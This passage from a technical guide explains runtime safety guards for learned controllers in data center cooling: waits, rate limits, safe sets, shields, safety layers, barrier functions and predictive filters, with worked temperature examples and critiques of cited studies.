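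ASHRAE (2024) corrected a similar fault in Guideline 36. One of its sequences adjusts the temperature setpoint for the water from the cooling towers in steps of 1 °F. Originally, it took another step only if the measured temperature was no more than 0.5 °F above the setpoint. If the load suddenly rose, the towers might be unable to cool the water that far, and the setpoint could stay stuck for hours, until the load or the outdoor humidity fell. The revised logic raises the setpoint by 1 °F when the water is too warm and the tower fans are running above 99% of full speed.

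Sometimes a plant won't settle because of the last step, and waiting longer only brings it closer to an alarm. *From Real-Time Optimization Techniques to an Autopilot for Steady-State Processes* (2021) describes a case study in which the plant had no stable state for some of the tested inputs. It oscillated or drifted slowly until an alarm shut it down.

When the maximum wait runs out, the guard therefore has to distinguish between these cases. If the swings began after the last step, it should reverse that step. If they follow the load, it can average over a full cycle. In the example room a 20-minute average is steady, so the controller can use it to judge the effect of a step. The peaks still have to stay below the condition limit, because servers can overheat during a peak even when the average temperature is safe.

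### When a wait blocks an urgent correction

Suppose the example room has settled at 26 °C with a setpoint of 24 °C, and the load jumps just as a 30-minute wait begins. If the wait applies to every command, the room passes 27 °C after about five minutes and reaches 28.4 °C by the end of the wait. A single command to 22.5 °C after five minutes would have prevented almost all of this.

Waits should therefore apply only to changes in the energy-saving direction. Guideline 36 has several exceptions of this kind. If a chiller in the current stage becomes unavailable, the plant can move to the next stage without completing the 15-minute minimum. When a plant is cooling its water without chillers, it starts a chiller after 20 minutes if the water is 2 °F too warm, but after only 10 minutes if the water is 4 °F too warm. Under the 2026 revision for fans, another fan also starts if the duct pressure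 has been more than 10% below its setpoint for five minutes, even if the airflow alone doesn't require one.

A protective command should also cancel the experiment in progress. Once the setpoint has dropped to 22.5 °C, the readings no longer show the effect of the earlier step, so the procedure has to start again from the new state.

Bypassing the timers that protect compressors can destroy the machine, so the controller has to plan ahead. Before it stops a chiller that can't restart for 15 minutes, it should check that the plant could handle the worst credible load jump without that chiller for that long.

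### Several controllers on one plant

Waiting gets harder when several controllers share a plant, because each one's steps disturb the readings that the others are waiting on. If they all require steady readings, a few that keep making small changes can hold up the rest. If they take turns instead, the waits add up. *LC-Opt* (Naug, Guillen and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulator of the Frontier supercomputer's cooling system, which has 25 units that distribute coolant to the server cabinets. If each unit took one step and then waited 30 minutes before the next unit's turn, one round would take twelve and a half hours.

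Controllers that barely affect one another can step at the same time, and only closely coupled ones have to take turns. Naug and colleagues treat server groups in the same cabinet as dependent on one another but groups in different cabinets as largely independent. Their simulator also has independent learned controllers for the cooling towers and the server cabinets, both acting on the same plant. On a real plant, a guard would have to coordinate those two, because warmer water from the towers affects the cooling every cabinet receives.

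Guideline 36 coordinates two setpoints with a priority rule. The tower water controller acts at intervals five minutes longer than the chilled water controller, and it must not lower its setpoint after an interval in which the chilled water setpoint has risen. Raising the chilled water setpoint usually has the larger effect on efficiency and would hide the effect of lowering the tower water setpoint. A central program can enforce such a rule by recording which setpoint moved last and when the next may move. It also needs a time limit on each turn, so that one failed controller can't block the others.

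### Mistaking a load change for the effect of a step

A change can give a misleading result even after the plant has settled. Suppose the controller raises the setpoint in the example room from 22 to 22.5 °C just as the server load falls and the heat offset drops from 2 to 1 °C. The room cools from 24 to 23.5 °C, which makes it look as if the warmer supply air cooled the room.

The delayed consequences are worse. If the controller keeps raising the setpoint until the room reaches 26 °C, the setpoint ends at 25 °C. When the servers return to their normal load, the room warms toward 27 °C, and a load jump would take it toward 29.5 °C. Each step looked safe because the controller tested it under a light load.

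The tower water sequence in ASHRAE Guideline 36 keeps lowering its setpoint as long as each step improves the combined efficiency of the chillers and towers. A change in load also affects this efficiency, and ASHRAE says the two effects cannot then be separated. The guideline therefore advises against the sequence for plants whose load changes quickly.

The simplest defense is the load condition in the settling test. If the load has changed too much since the step, the guard discards the result and restarts the wait. For an important decision, the controller can also return the setpoint to its old value, wait, then repeat the step and wait again. A real effect should disappear and then reappear. This takes two more waits, so it suits a new plant or a surprising result better than everyday operation.

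### Computing loads that change in seconds

According to *The intelligent loop* (Talib, 2025), large AI clusters cause frequent and unpredictable swings in cooling demand, which can lead to unstable temperatures and excessive chiller cycling. Loads from AI computing therefore cannot be assumed to move in one direction for hours, and several complete swings may occur during a 15-minute wait.

Phaidra (2026), a company that sells learned controllers for data centers, announced in March that it had tested one on live, liquid-cooled AI clusters. Thousands of processors there can go from idle to full power within seconds. Conventional controllers respond only after the coolant has warmed, which the company says takes three to five minutes. Phaidra's controller reads the power draw of the server racks and changes the cooling setpoints before most of the heat reaches the coolant. The company reports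 that it responds in under 10 seconds, with 75 to 80% less temperature overshoot than well-tuned PID controllers.

These are Phaidra's figures for its own product, and the announcement gives the overshoot as a percentage, without temperatures. The delay Phaidra attributes to conventional control is also several times the 30 to 50 seconds in the liquid-cooling study described earlier. The principle is still sound, because power draw rises before temperature does. A controller that uses power draw therefore gains time that tuning a temperature loop cannot provide.

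Such a controller can't wait for the plant to settle after every command, so an engineer has to separate the fast commands from the slow ones. The controller adjusts coolant flow and valve positions within seconds to follow the measured power, subject to command and rate limits but with no stability period. It changes the supply temperature and the number of chillers slowly, in steps with waits between them. The fast commands have to absorb load swings during those waits.

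The slow layer also can't rely on a measurement from one moment. A supply temperature that settles well while the processors are idle may be several degrees too warm a few seconds later, when the load rises. Each step must therefore leave enough margin for full load, even if the load is low during the test. In the example room with no fast layer, the supply temperature must stay at or below the worst-case limit of 22.5 °C.

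## Checking where a command leads before allowing it

A setpoint can be within its range, change slowly enough and come after the required wait, yet still leave the plant in a state where no later command can prevent a breach. Limits on single commands miss this because a command's safety depends on what the controller can do next. Look-ahead checks are meant to catch such commands. Su, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems*, describe the same problem in electricity grids, where limiting the actions is straightforward but keeping the grid's next state acceptable is hard.

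### When the next reading looks fine

Suppose the example room has settled at 26 °C with a setpoint of 24 °C, and the load jumps just before a decision. The simplest check predicts the temperature one step ahead, which is again 26.98 °C if the setpoint stays at 24 °C. This is below the 27 °C limit, so the setpoint passes. At the next decision, a rate limit of 0.5 °C allows nothing colder than 23.5 °C, and even at that setpoint the room reaches 27.38 °C, as in the earlier rate-limit example. Every other permitted setpoint is warmer and makes the breach worse, so they all fail the check, but by then the breach is unavoidable.

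A two-step prediction would have revealed the problem but not solved it. Even if the controller had lowered the setpoint to 23.5 °C immediately and to 23 °C five minutes later, the readings would have been 26.79 and 27.07 °C. The mistake was letting the room rest at a setpoint of 24 °C earlier, with such a tight rate limit.

With slightly more margin, a check that looks further ahead does prevent the breach. Suppose the load jumps when the setpoint is 23.5 °C and the room is at 25.5 °C, and the controller requests a setpoint of 24 °C. A one-step check predicts 26.68 °C and allows the increase. The room then peaks at 27.32 °C, however hard the controller cools afterward. A longer check rejects the increase. If the setpoint stays at 23.5 °C for that decision and then falls by 0.5 °C at a time, the room peaks at 26.93 °C.

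### The safe set

The safe set contains every state from which some sequence of permitted commands keeps the plant within its condition limits from then on, under any disturbance the design allows for. A command is safe if it is certain to lead to a state in the set. After a safe command, the controller therefore has at least one safe command available for its next decision.

The state has to include everything that restricts future commands. In the example room, that means the temperature, the heat offset and the last setpoint. A room at 26 °C after a load jump is in the safe set if the last setpoint was 22.5 °C, but outside it if the last setpoint was 24 °C. In a chiller plant, the state also includes the time left on each compressor timer.

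An engineer can find the set by working backward. If the last setpoint was 23 °C, the next can be 22.5 °C, which sends the room toward 27 °C and no higher, so any reading up to 27 °C is safe. If the last setpoint was 23.5 °C, the next can be 23 °C, which sends the room toward 27.5 °C for five minutes. To end those five minutes at or below 27 °C, it must start no warmer than

27.5 − (27.5 − 27) ÷ 0.607 = 26.67 °C, rounded down.

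Repeating this for warmer setpoints gives the whole safe set after a load jump, with cooling steps of 0.5 °C:

| Last setpoint | Warmest room with a safe continuation |
|---|---|
| 23.0 °C or lower | 27.00 °C |
| 23.5 °C | 26.67 °C |
| 24.0 °C | 25.81 °C |
| 24.5 °C | 24.07 °C |
| 25.0 °C | 20.88 °C |

### The warmest setpoint at which the room can rest

The load can also jump just after a decision, when the controller can't react for five minutes. A resting setpoint therefore needs enough margin for both that delay and the rate limit.

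Call the resting setpoint u, so that the room itself rests at u + 2. If the controller never reacts, u can be no higher than the worst-case limit of 22.5 °C. If the controller lowers the setpoint by 0.5 °C at every decision, the room warms as follows:

| Minutes after the jump | Room was heading for | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | u + 4.5 | u + 2.98 |
| 10 | u + 4.0 | u + 3.38 |
| 15 | u + 3.5 | u + 3.43 |
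| 20 | u + 3.0 | u + 3.26 |

The peak is u + 3.43, so u can be at most 27 − 3.43 = 23.57 °C, or 23.5 °C on equipment that accepts only half degrees. With cooling steps of 1.5 °C, the peak is u + 2.99, so the resting setpoint can be 24 °C. The ability to react therefore allows the supply air to be 1 to 1.5 °C warmer all day, even if the load jumps only once a month.

### Shields built from a formal model

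For a plant with a limited number of states, a program can compute the safe set in advance. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, do this in five steps:

1. Write the safety requirement in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time, such as "the level is always below 100 liters".
2. Describe the plant coarsely as a finite set of states, and list every state that each command could lead to. This description is the abstraction.
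3. Combine the two into a game in which the environment may choose any outcome the abstraction allows and the controller chooses the commands.
4. Start with all the states that meet the requirement. Delete those from which the environment can force a violation whatever the controller does, and repeat until there is nothing left to delete. The remaining states are the winning region W, which is another name for the safe set.
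5. While the plant runs, allow a command only if the state it leads to is in W.

Their example is a hot water tank that holds 100 liters. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 liters per second, and up to 1 liter per second drains out. To limit wear, the valve must hold each new position for at least three seconds. The level can rise by up to 6 liters in that time, so the shield forbids opening the valve above 93 liters. A shield that checked only the next second would allow the valve to open at 97 liters, and the tank could overflow before the valve was allowed to close. A chiller with a minimum running time presents the same problem over a longer period.

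The shield can either give the learned controller a list of safe commands or replace an unsafe command after the controller chooses it. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the requirement always holds and that the shield never runs out of commands. They also prove that it blocks no more than necessary, given what the abstraction rules out.

The safety guarantee depends on the abstraction. If the real plant does something the abstraction excludes, the construction counts this as a win for the controller, and the guarantee no longer applies. For example, if the tank's pipe delivered 3 liters per second, opening the valve at 93 liters would bring the level to 102. A reviewer should therefore compare the abstraction with the plant's worst measured behavior, including during faults.

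The other constraint is the number of states. If the example room's temperature is divided into 70 intervals of 0.1 °C, with 15 setpoints and two load levels, there are 70 × 15 × 2 = 2,100 states. A second temperature sensor raises this to 147,000, and a third to more than 10 million. Shields therefore suit on-off decisions and timers, such as chiller staging, better than they suit a server floor with dozens of sensors.

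### The linear safety layer

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, wanted a check that could handle continuous commands and learn from ordinary logs, with data center cooling as one of the intended uses. Their safety layer predicts each limited reading one step ahead:

predicted reading = current reading + g·a.

Here a is the list of commands and g lists how much each command moves the reading. A neural network computes g from the current state. Multiplying the two lists item by item and adding the results gives g·a. If the prediction exceeds the limit C, the layer finds the smallest correction, measured by the sum of squared changes:

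λ = max(0, (current reading + g·a − C) ÷ g·g)

corrected a = a − λg.

If the example room is at 26.8 °C after a load jump, a setpoint of 22.3 °C would hold it steady. The formula assumes that a command of zero leaves the temperature unchanged, so a is measured from 22.3 °C. The controller requests 23.5 °C, which makes a = 1.2. Each degree of setpoint changes the room temperature by 0.393 °C in five minutes, so the predicted temperature is 26.8 + 0.393 × 1.2 = 27.27 °C, which is 0.272 °C over the limit. Then λ = 0.272 ÷ 0.154 = 1.76, and the corrected command is 1.2 − 1.76 × 0.393 = 0.51. This lowers the requested setpoint to 22.81 °C and the predicted temperature to the 27 °C limit. With several commands, the layer changes each in proportion to its effect on the reading.

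Dalal and colleagues trained the model on 1,000 episodes of random commands for each of four simulated tasks, in which a ball or a spaceship had to reach a target without touching the boundaries. With the layer, the learned controller never violated a limit in ten training runs per task. Penalties in the reward did not prevent violations at any setting they tried. Training the model on episodes that each repeated one random command made its predictions more accurate but the safety layer worse, so prediction accuracy was a poor guide, as it was for the models that ignored their commands in the 2022 trials.

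The method works for plants where a correction takes effect within one or a few steps. It also needs a safety margin before each limit. In the ball tasks, the layer began correcting commands 0.1 units from the walls of a space 1 unit wide. The formula also assumes that a feasible correction exists and that at most one limit requires a correction at a time. If two do, it corrects for the one with the larger λ and may leave the other violated.

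The formula also contains no command limits. When the example room is at 26.98 °C with a setpoint of 24 °C, the safety layer outputs a command of 22.53 °C. A rate limiter placed after the layer would raise that to 23.5 °C, and the room would overheat even though the layer's command was safe. A look-ahead check therefore has to include any limiter that follows it in its calculation.

### Control barrier functions

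A control barrier function limits how fast the plant may approach its limit. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, start with a function h that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. For the example room, the obvious choice is h = 27 − y. The guard then requires

dh/dt ≥ −k × h,

where k is a positive constant. Far from the limit, the room may warm quickly. At the limit, h is zero and the room may not warm at all. (The general form allows any increasing function of h that passes through zero.) Among the commands that satisfy this condition, the guard sends the one closest to the controller's request.

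Putting the room's equation into the condition gives

u ≤ y − d + 10k × (27 − y).

With y = 26 °C and d = 4.5 °C, the highest permitted setpoint is 22 °C for k = 0.05 per minute, 22.5 °C for k = 0.1 and 23.5 °C for k = 0.2. At k = 0.1, which is one divided by the time constant, y cancels out and the rule becomes u ≤ 27 − d. This is the computed command limit from the section on hard limits, so that limit is already a barrier function.

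Ames and colleagues state the guarantee as a theorem. If every state has a permitted command that satisfies the condition, a plant that starts in the safe region stays there. If noise or a wrong model pushes the plant out of that region, h becomes negative and the condition forces it to rise, which brings the plant back.

The theorem covers controllers that adjust continuously, but the example room's controller acts every five minutes. Between decisions, the setpoint stays fixed as the room warms, so a large k allows too high a setpoint. At a room temperature of 26 °C with k = 0.4, the formula permits a setpoint of up to 25.5 °C, so the controller may send its maximum of 25 °C. The room then reaches 27.38 °C before the next decision. For this room, k must be no more than 1 ÷ (10 × 0.393), or 0.25 per minute.

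Command limits are a more serious problem, because the basic version of the optimization assumes that any command is possible. If the last setpoint was 24 °C and the condition requires 22.5 °C, a controller limited to steps of 0.5 °C has no valid command. Then 27 − y is not a barrier function for this room, because the definition requires that in every state some permitted command satisfies the condition.

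For such plants, Ames and colleagues build h from a backup maneuver, such as hard braking in a car:

h(state) = the smallest margin reached during the backup maneuver from that state.

In the example room, the maneuver lowers the setpoint by 0.5 °C at every decision. For a room resting at setpoint u, the smallest margin after a load jump is 27 − (u + 3.43) = 23.57 − u. This margin is positive as long as u is below 23.57 °C, the limit already calculated.

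The command must also affect the rate of change of h directly. If a command changes a pump's speed, which changes the water temperature and then the air temperature, the command does not appear in the basic condition, so there is nothing to adjust. Ames and colleagues describe an extended condition for such chains that also requires the higher rates of change of h.

### Predictive safety filters

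A predictive safety filter avoids computing the safe set. At each decision it looks for a single safe plan that starts with the requested command, or with one as close to it as possible. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, set out the method, which solves this problem at every step:

minimize the distance between u₀ and the request, subject to

- xᵢ₊₁ = f(xᵢ, uᵢ), the model's predictions, starting from the measured state
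- every predicted state xᵢ within the condition limits
- every planned command uᵢ within the command limits
- the final state x_N in a terminal set, where a known backup controller can keep the plant safe indefinitely.

If a plan exists, the filter sends its first command and keeps the rest in reserve. If the filter can't find a full-length plan at the next decision, it searches for one that is a step shorter. With a correct model it always finds one, because the rest of the previous plan still works. If full-length searches keep failing, the plans get shorter until the plant is in the terminal set, where the backup controller takes over.

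For the example room, the terminal set can be any state with a setpoint of 22.5 °C or less and a reading of 27 °C or less. The backup controller holds the setpoint. If the first command may be 24 °C, reaching 22.5 °C in steps of 0.5 °C takes four commands (24, 23.5, 23 and 22.5 °C), so the plan must cover at least four steps. The rate limit is a constraint on the plan, so the filter accounts for it automatically. In the earlier case, where the room is at 25.5 °C after a load jump and the learned controller requests 24 °C, the filter would send 23.59 °C.

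Real plants need a tested terminal set. *Safe Exploration for Identifying Linear Systems via Robust Optimization*, a 2017 paper on data center cooling, suggests a suitable backup, which is to run the fans and water flow at very high settings. This is expensive but generally keeps the cold air below its temperature limit.

To allow for model error, the filter tightens the condition limits progressively along the plan. Wabersich and Zeilinger reduce them at step i by the fraction

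εᵢ = ε × (1 − √ρⁱ) ÷ (1 − √ρ),

where ε is the tightening at the first step and ρ, a number between 0 and 1, describes how slowly feedback removes a deviation. Their demonstration taught a simulated pendulum to swing upright without overshooting. It used ε = 0.02, ρ = 0.99 and plans of 20 steps, so the limits at the last step were 38% tighter. The pendulum learned the task in eight attempts, about 30 seconds in total, without breaking a limit.

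The same reasoning applies to errors measured in degrees. If the example room's model can be wrong by 0.1 °C per step, the error can grow to 0.16 °C after two steps and 0.20 °C after three, levelling off at 0.25 °C. The temperature peaks at the third reading after a load jump, so the warmest resting setpoint falls by 0.20 °C, from 23.57 to 23.37 °C.

The proof guarantees that the plant stays within its limits at all times with a probability the designer chooses. This guarantee requires a feasible first plan, a working backup controller and model errors small enough for the chosen tightening. The theorem shows that a small enough error bound exists but doesn't give its value. Wabersich and Zeilinger suggest finding it through repeated simulation, which again requires a realistic range of possible plants. More recent work, such as *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic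 Neural Network Dynamics* (2026), applies these filters to neural network models that estimate their own uncertainty. The ensemble margin in the 2022 trials served a similar purpose without a terminal set.

### When the model is wrong

All four methods depend on predictions, and small errors can use up a thin margin. If the example room rests with a setpoint of 23.5 °C, the calculation promises a peak of 26.93 °C after a load jump. Here is what happens if one assumption is wrong:

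| What differs from the model | Peak temperature |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 26.93 °C |
| Time constant is 20 minutes instead of 10 | 26.51 °C |
| Time constant is 5 minutes instead of 10 | 27.35 °C |
| Heat offset jumps to 5 °C instead of 4.5 °C | 27.32 °C |
| The first command to lower the setpoint never arrives | 27.25 °C |

A room that responds faster than expected is dangerous here because it warms more before the controller can act. In the settling test, the danger was a room that responds more slowly than expected, so an engineer can't use one "conservative" time constant in every guard.

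*Safe Exploration for Identifying Linear Systems via Robust Optimization* describes a more robust method, which accepts a command only if it is safe under every plausible model. If the time constant could be anywhere from 5 to 20 minutes, the command must be safe even for the fastest room, with a time constant of 5 minutes, and the warmest resting setpoint drops to 23.15 °C.

*Toward Physics-Guided Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Green Data Center Cooling Control* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compared several prediction models in a simulated data center. The temperature limit was 32 °C, and the controller acted every 15 minutes. With each model, the guard predicted the temperature one step ahead and made the smallest correction to the command that kept the prediction under the limit.

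Over 50 days of learning, a linear layer like that of Dalal and colleagues allowed hundreds of violations, as did a physics-based model that assumed the room would settle within each 15-minute period. A model with the same heat balance that also tracked the room's gradual response allowed only five. Modelling this gradual response made far more difference than replacing the linear model with physics. Part of the linear layer's poor result may come from its training data, since the study aimed to avoid needing records of random commands.

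The physics-based models needed only records from safe operation, because the heat balance also holds at temperatures absent from those records. A neural network trained on the same kind of records predicted unsafe conditions poorly.

The five violations occurred when the server load was constant within each period. When Wang and colleagues instead used a recorded load from 4,000 servers, which changed every minute, the same guard allowed 42 violations. A version that assumed the steepest rise in load seen in the records reduced this to 18, while the data center's average power rose only from 81.3 to 82.2 kW. However, the records cover only four days, so their steepest rise is a weak bound on how fast the load may rise next year.

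### When no command passes, or time runs out

A filter can fail to find an acceptable plan even when its software works correctly. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warn that small deviations from the model's assumptions can make their original filter fail. They add a second optimization that always has a solution because it may exceed the limits on the plant's state, with a penalty for doing so. This optimization guides the plant back to states where the original filter works.

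In the room at 26 °C with a setpoint of 24 °C, such a recovery plan would lower the setpoint by 0.5 °C immediately and again at every later decision, and the room would peak at 27.07 °C. If the filter's software instead reported an error and the guard held the last command for one more decision, the peak would be 27.43 °C. A result of "no safe command found" should therefore trigger both the strongest protective response available and an alarm.

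Computing time is less of a problem for slow plants. The physics-based guard of Wang and colleagues searched a grid of possible commands in at most 0.2 seconds, with 15 minutes between decisions. But it had only two commands to correct and one step to predict, and each extra command multiplies the size of such a grid. A guard that corrects dozens of valves every 30 seconds needs a strict deadline for its search. If the search doesn't finish in time, the guard can send the next command from its stored plan, but it should never send the unchecked request.

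### A power cap on district cooling

One-step checks work well when the quantity being limited responds immediately to the command. *District Cooling System Control for Providing Operating Reserve* (Yu, Hui and colleagues, 2021) simulates a plant that sends chilled water to 12 buildings in Hengqin, China. When the grid runs short of power, the plant has to keep its power consumption below 60 MW for 15 minutes. The learned controller adjusts the water flow to each building, and a safety layer enforces the cap.

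The layer first predicts the power:

next power = total water flow × heat capacity of water × (return − supply temperature) ÷ efficiency,

where the efficiency is the cooling produced per unit of electricity. If the result is above the cap, the layer corrects each building's requested change in flow:

corrected change = requested change + μ × requested change + v × current flow,

with μ and v zero or negative and as close to zero as the cap allows. For example, if the plant draws 58 MW and the controller requests 5% more flow everywhere, the prediction is 60.9 MW. Setting v to −0.0155 cuts the increase to 3.45% and brings the power to 60 MW. Anyone who copies the method should note that the paper's printed constraints leave out the current flow, which has to be added to the corrected change before comparing the result with the cap.

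The layer kept power below the cap throughout, while the learned controller without it exceeded the cap by more than 40 MW at times during training. A conventional controller took about five minutes to get under 60 MW and later went over again. After the 15 minutes, power under the conventional controller rebounded to 114 MW as the buildings cooled down, well above the normal peak of 96 MW. A second version of the layer also capped power during recovery, which prevented a new peak.

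A one-step check suits power because power falls as soon as the flow does. Room temperature responds more slowly, and the layer doesn't limit it; comfort was only part of the reward. In the 15-minute test, every building stayed within 1 °C of its target, but when the cap lasted more than 30 minutes, some drifted by up to 1.5 °C.

The layer also can't enforce a cap the plant can't meet. When the cap was below 45 MW, the minimum water flows alone made the plant exceed it. An operator should calculate the lowest cap the plant can meet before promising a reduction to the grid.

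The evidence comes entirely from simulation, and the layer predicted power with the same energy balance as the simulated plant. The absolute figures are also doubtful, because the plant's stated cooling capacity of 144 MW would need only about 26 MW of electricity at the stated efficiency of 5.5. The study shows that the correction works when the energy balance is right, but a real plant would need a power meter and a margin for changes in efficiency.

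### A power-grid shield tested in 2026

Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, tested a safety shield on simulated transmission grids. The shield simulates each proposed action one step ahead and rejects it if the loading on any power line would exceed a limit. Loading is the line's load as a share of what it can carry without overheating.

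Malik combined the shield with two learned controllers, a single policy and a two-level controller whose high-level policy chooses from a short list of actions. Malik trained both on a small grid, then tested them on that grid and, without retraining, on a large one. In some of the small-grid tests, a line failed. Each run lasted up to 200 steps and ended early if the grid collapsed.

| Test | Controller | Steps survived | Average peak loading | Interventions per run |
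|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small grid, normal | Single policy | 164.3 | 0.92 | Not reported |
| Small grid, normal | Single policy with shield | 187.6 | 0.89 | Not reported |
| Small grid, line failure | Single policy | 50.4 | 1.21 | 0 |
| Small grid, line failure | Single policy with shield | 158.0 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Small grid, line failure | Two-level with shield | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Large grid | Single policy | 200 | 0.88 | 0 |
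| Large grid | Shield without the two-level policy | 200 | 0.91 | 18.8 |
| Large grid | Two-level without shield | 200 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Large grid | Two-level with shield | 200 | 0.87 | 12.4 |

With the shield, the single policy survived about three times as long after a line failure. But its average peak loading was still 1.14, or 14% over the limit, even though Malik describes safety as a hard constraint that holds whatever the policy does. The likely reason is that the controller lacked safe options. According to the paper's appendix, it could only disconnect a line or do nothing, and the shield replaced every rejected action with doing nothing. Doing nothing after a line failure can also lead to an overload, and the appendix doesn't mention any check for that. The main text instead describes a search for the closest safe action, and the two parts give different loading thresholds, 1.0 and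 0.98, so it's unclear which shield produced the results.

The two-level controller did best after a line failure, but little of that result can be credited to its shield, which intervened only five times in 20 runs (an average of 0.25 per run). The table of line-failure results has no row for the two-level controller without its shield, so the shield's contribution is unknown. On the large grid, every controller survived all 200 steps, even the single policy without any protection, so that test was too easy to show whether a shield prevents collapse.

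The results come from few runs: 30 in normal conditions on the small grid, 20 with line failures, and apparently five, the paper's default, on the large grid. The paper gives only averages, with no measure of how much the runs varied, so a difference in peak loading of 0.88 against 0.87 over five runs means very little.

The shield's forward model is the more basic limitation. Malik writes that the shield predicts with the environment model, meaning the simulator that also produced the test results, so its model of the grid's lines, connections and physics was essentially perfect. A real operator works with estimated line properties, delayed measurements and sometimes a wrong record of which switches are closed. Malik acknowledges that a real grid would need a fast, reliable substitute model, but the experiments don't include one. A simple extension would be to give the shield a deliberately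 wrong copy of the grid, for example with line resistances off by 10%, and count how many overloads it then lets through.

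## Training a controller with the guards in place

Engineers can keep the guards running throughout training or add them only when the controller goes live. A controller that learns on a real plant needs the guards from its first exploratory command. Either approach is possible in a simulator, because no equipment can break.

Adding guards after training changes the effect of a controller's commands. Suppose a controller for the example room trains in a simulator with no rate limit. It can safely hold a setpoint of 24 °C, because it can lower the setpoint by several degrees as soon as the load jumps. On the real plant, a guard limits each cut in the setpoint to 0.5 °C, and the same jump can keep the room above 27 °C for 19 minutes. A controller that trains with the rate limit would encounter this breach in the simulator and could learn to hold 23.5 °C instead.

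Guards can also speed up learning, since they leave fewer commands to try. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) found that controllers with guards learned about as fast as those without, or faster, and performed better early in training. They also note that a controller that never reaches an unsafe state may learn less about how the plant behaves.

### Replacing, projecting and masking

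Krasowski and colleagues classify guards by how they handle unsafe commands. Suppose the warmest safe setpoint in the example room is 24 °C and the controller outputs 25 °C.

- **Replacement** discards the request and sends a different safe command. This can be a backup controller's choice, such as 22.5 °C, or a random value from the safe range of 18 to 24 °C.
- **Projection** sends the closest safe command, here 24 °C. Clipping, the linear safety layer and predictive safety filters all do this.
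- **Masking** removes the unsafe commands before the controller chooses. If the choice is how many chillers to run, the guard deletes the unsafe numbers from the list. For a continuous setpoint, it can squeeze the controller's whole output range into the safe range:

sent setpoint = 18 + (output − 18) × (24 − 18) ÷ (25 − 18).

An output of 25 °C then becomes 24 °C, and an output of 21.5 °C becomes 21 °C. The program in the 2022 building trials never generated a candidate outside its command limits, which is a form of masking.

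The choice of guard affects which commands the controller tries during training. Projection moves every unsafe request to the edge of the safe range, so the training data cluster there. Krasowski and colleagues noticed that this could also leave fewer safe commands for the next step, and almost none after a few unsafe requests in a row. Random replacement spreads the data over the whole safe range. Masking keeps the controller's own pattern of exploration, but Krasowski and colleagues' masking method for continuous commands works only if each command's safe range is independent of the others and has the same midpoint as its full range. Meeting these conditions in a real plant may require excluding many safe commands.

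### Which command to record

Reinforcement learning trains on records of a state, a command, a reward and the next state. When a guard changes a request for 25 °C to 24 °C, the record can take four forms:

| Record | Command stored | Reward stored |
|---|---|---|
| Own command | 25 °C | As measured |
| Own command with penalty | 25 °C | Measured reward minus a penalty |
| Executed command | 24 °C | As measured |
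| Both | One record of each of the two previous kinds | |

If the record stores the command the controller requested, it treats the guard as part of the plant. It then shows that requesting 25 °C leads to a room at 26 °C, which is correct as long as the guard stays the same. A record of the executed command describes only the plant, so it remains correct with or without the guard.

A learned model of the plant needs the executed command, which is why the hotel system described earlier records what the valve did. For a learned policy, the right command to record depends on the algorithm. On-policy algorithms assume that the current policy chose every command in the data, so executed commands that came from a guard can distort their training. Off-policy algorithms can learn from commands from any source. With a masked list, the controller's command and the executed command are always the same,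 but with a rescaled setpoint, the record should hold the controller's own output. Logging both commands takes almost no extra effort and lets engineers change their choice later.

### What the benchmarks found

Krasowski and colleagues compared the three kinds of guard on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum upright and holding a drone at a fixed point. They used five learning algorithms, counting one algorithm's continuous and discrete versions separately, with ten random starts for each. All the guards relied on the same precomputed safe set.

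Unguarded controllers still broke the limits after learning leveled off, while controllers with any of the guards never did. On the drone task, random replacement earned the highest average reward and intervened much less often than projection. Subtracting a penalty for each intervention improved both methods, and their average reward then exceeded that of the unguarded controllers. Storing the executed command helped projection but made replacement worse, probably because replacement changes commands more.

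In projection, small numerical errors also sometimes left the optimizer without a solution, so the method needed an earlier plan or a backup controller as a fallback. Krasowski and colleagues advise against projection unless a team already has a barrier function or a predictive controller to build on.

That advice may not carry over to cooling. In both tasks the goal lies well inside the safe region, so a command that moves away from the limits usually earns more reward. In a cooling plant, the setpoint that uses the least energy is often right at the limit. If the controller requests 24.1 °C, projection lowers it to 24.0 °C, while a random replacement averages 21 °C and wastes energy.

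A later benchmark, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025), includes a task closer to building control, a simulated building with a heat pump and a battery. The other tasks are a pendulum, a drone and a vehicle that steers around obstacles. The paper compares only different ways of learning with projection, so its results don't show whether replacement or masking would do better in the building.

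### Why the state needs the last command and the timers

Reinforcement learning assumes that the state and the command together determine what is likely to happen next. Rate limits and waits break this assumption unless the state includes the values the guard has stored from earlier steps.

Suppose the example room is at 26 °C after a load jump, the controller requests a setpoint of 22.5 °C, and the guard limits cooling steps to 0.5 °C. If the last setpoint was 22.5 °C, the guard sends 22.5 °C and the room reaches 26.39 °C five minutes later. If the last setpoint was 24 °C, the guard sends 23.5 °C and the room reaches 26.79 °C. A controller whose only inputs are the temperature and the load can't distinguish these cases. If they are equally common in the data, it will predict 26.59 °C, which is off by 0.2 °C in each case.

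Timers cause the same problem. During a 30-minute wait, the guard blocks any increase in the setpoint, so if the controller's state doesn't include the timer, identical requests sometimes work and sometimes do nothing. Including the timer also lets the controller learn to plan around the wait, for example by saving its one permitted change for a larger increase that will soon be worthwhile.

The state should generally include everything the guard uses to decide. For a rate limit, that is the last command the guard sent, which may differ from the last one the controller requested. For a moving average of five outputs, it is the previous four outputs, and for a settling test, it is the recent readings and the load at the time of the last step. Krasowski and colleagues note that researchers often add quantities that matter for safety to the state.

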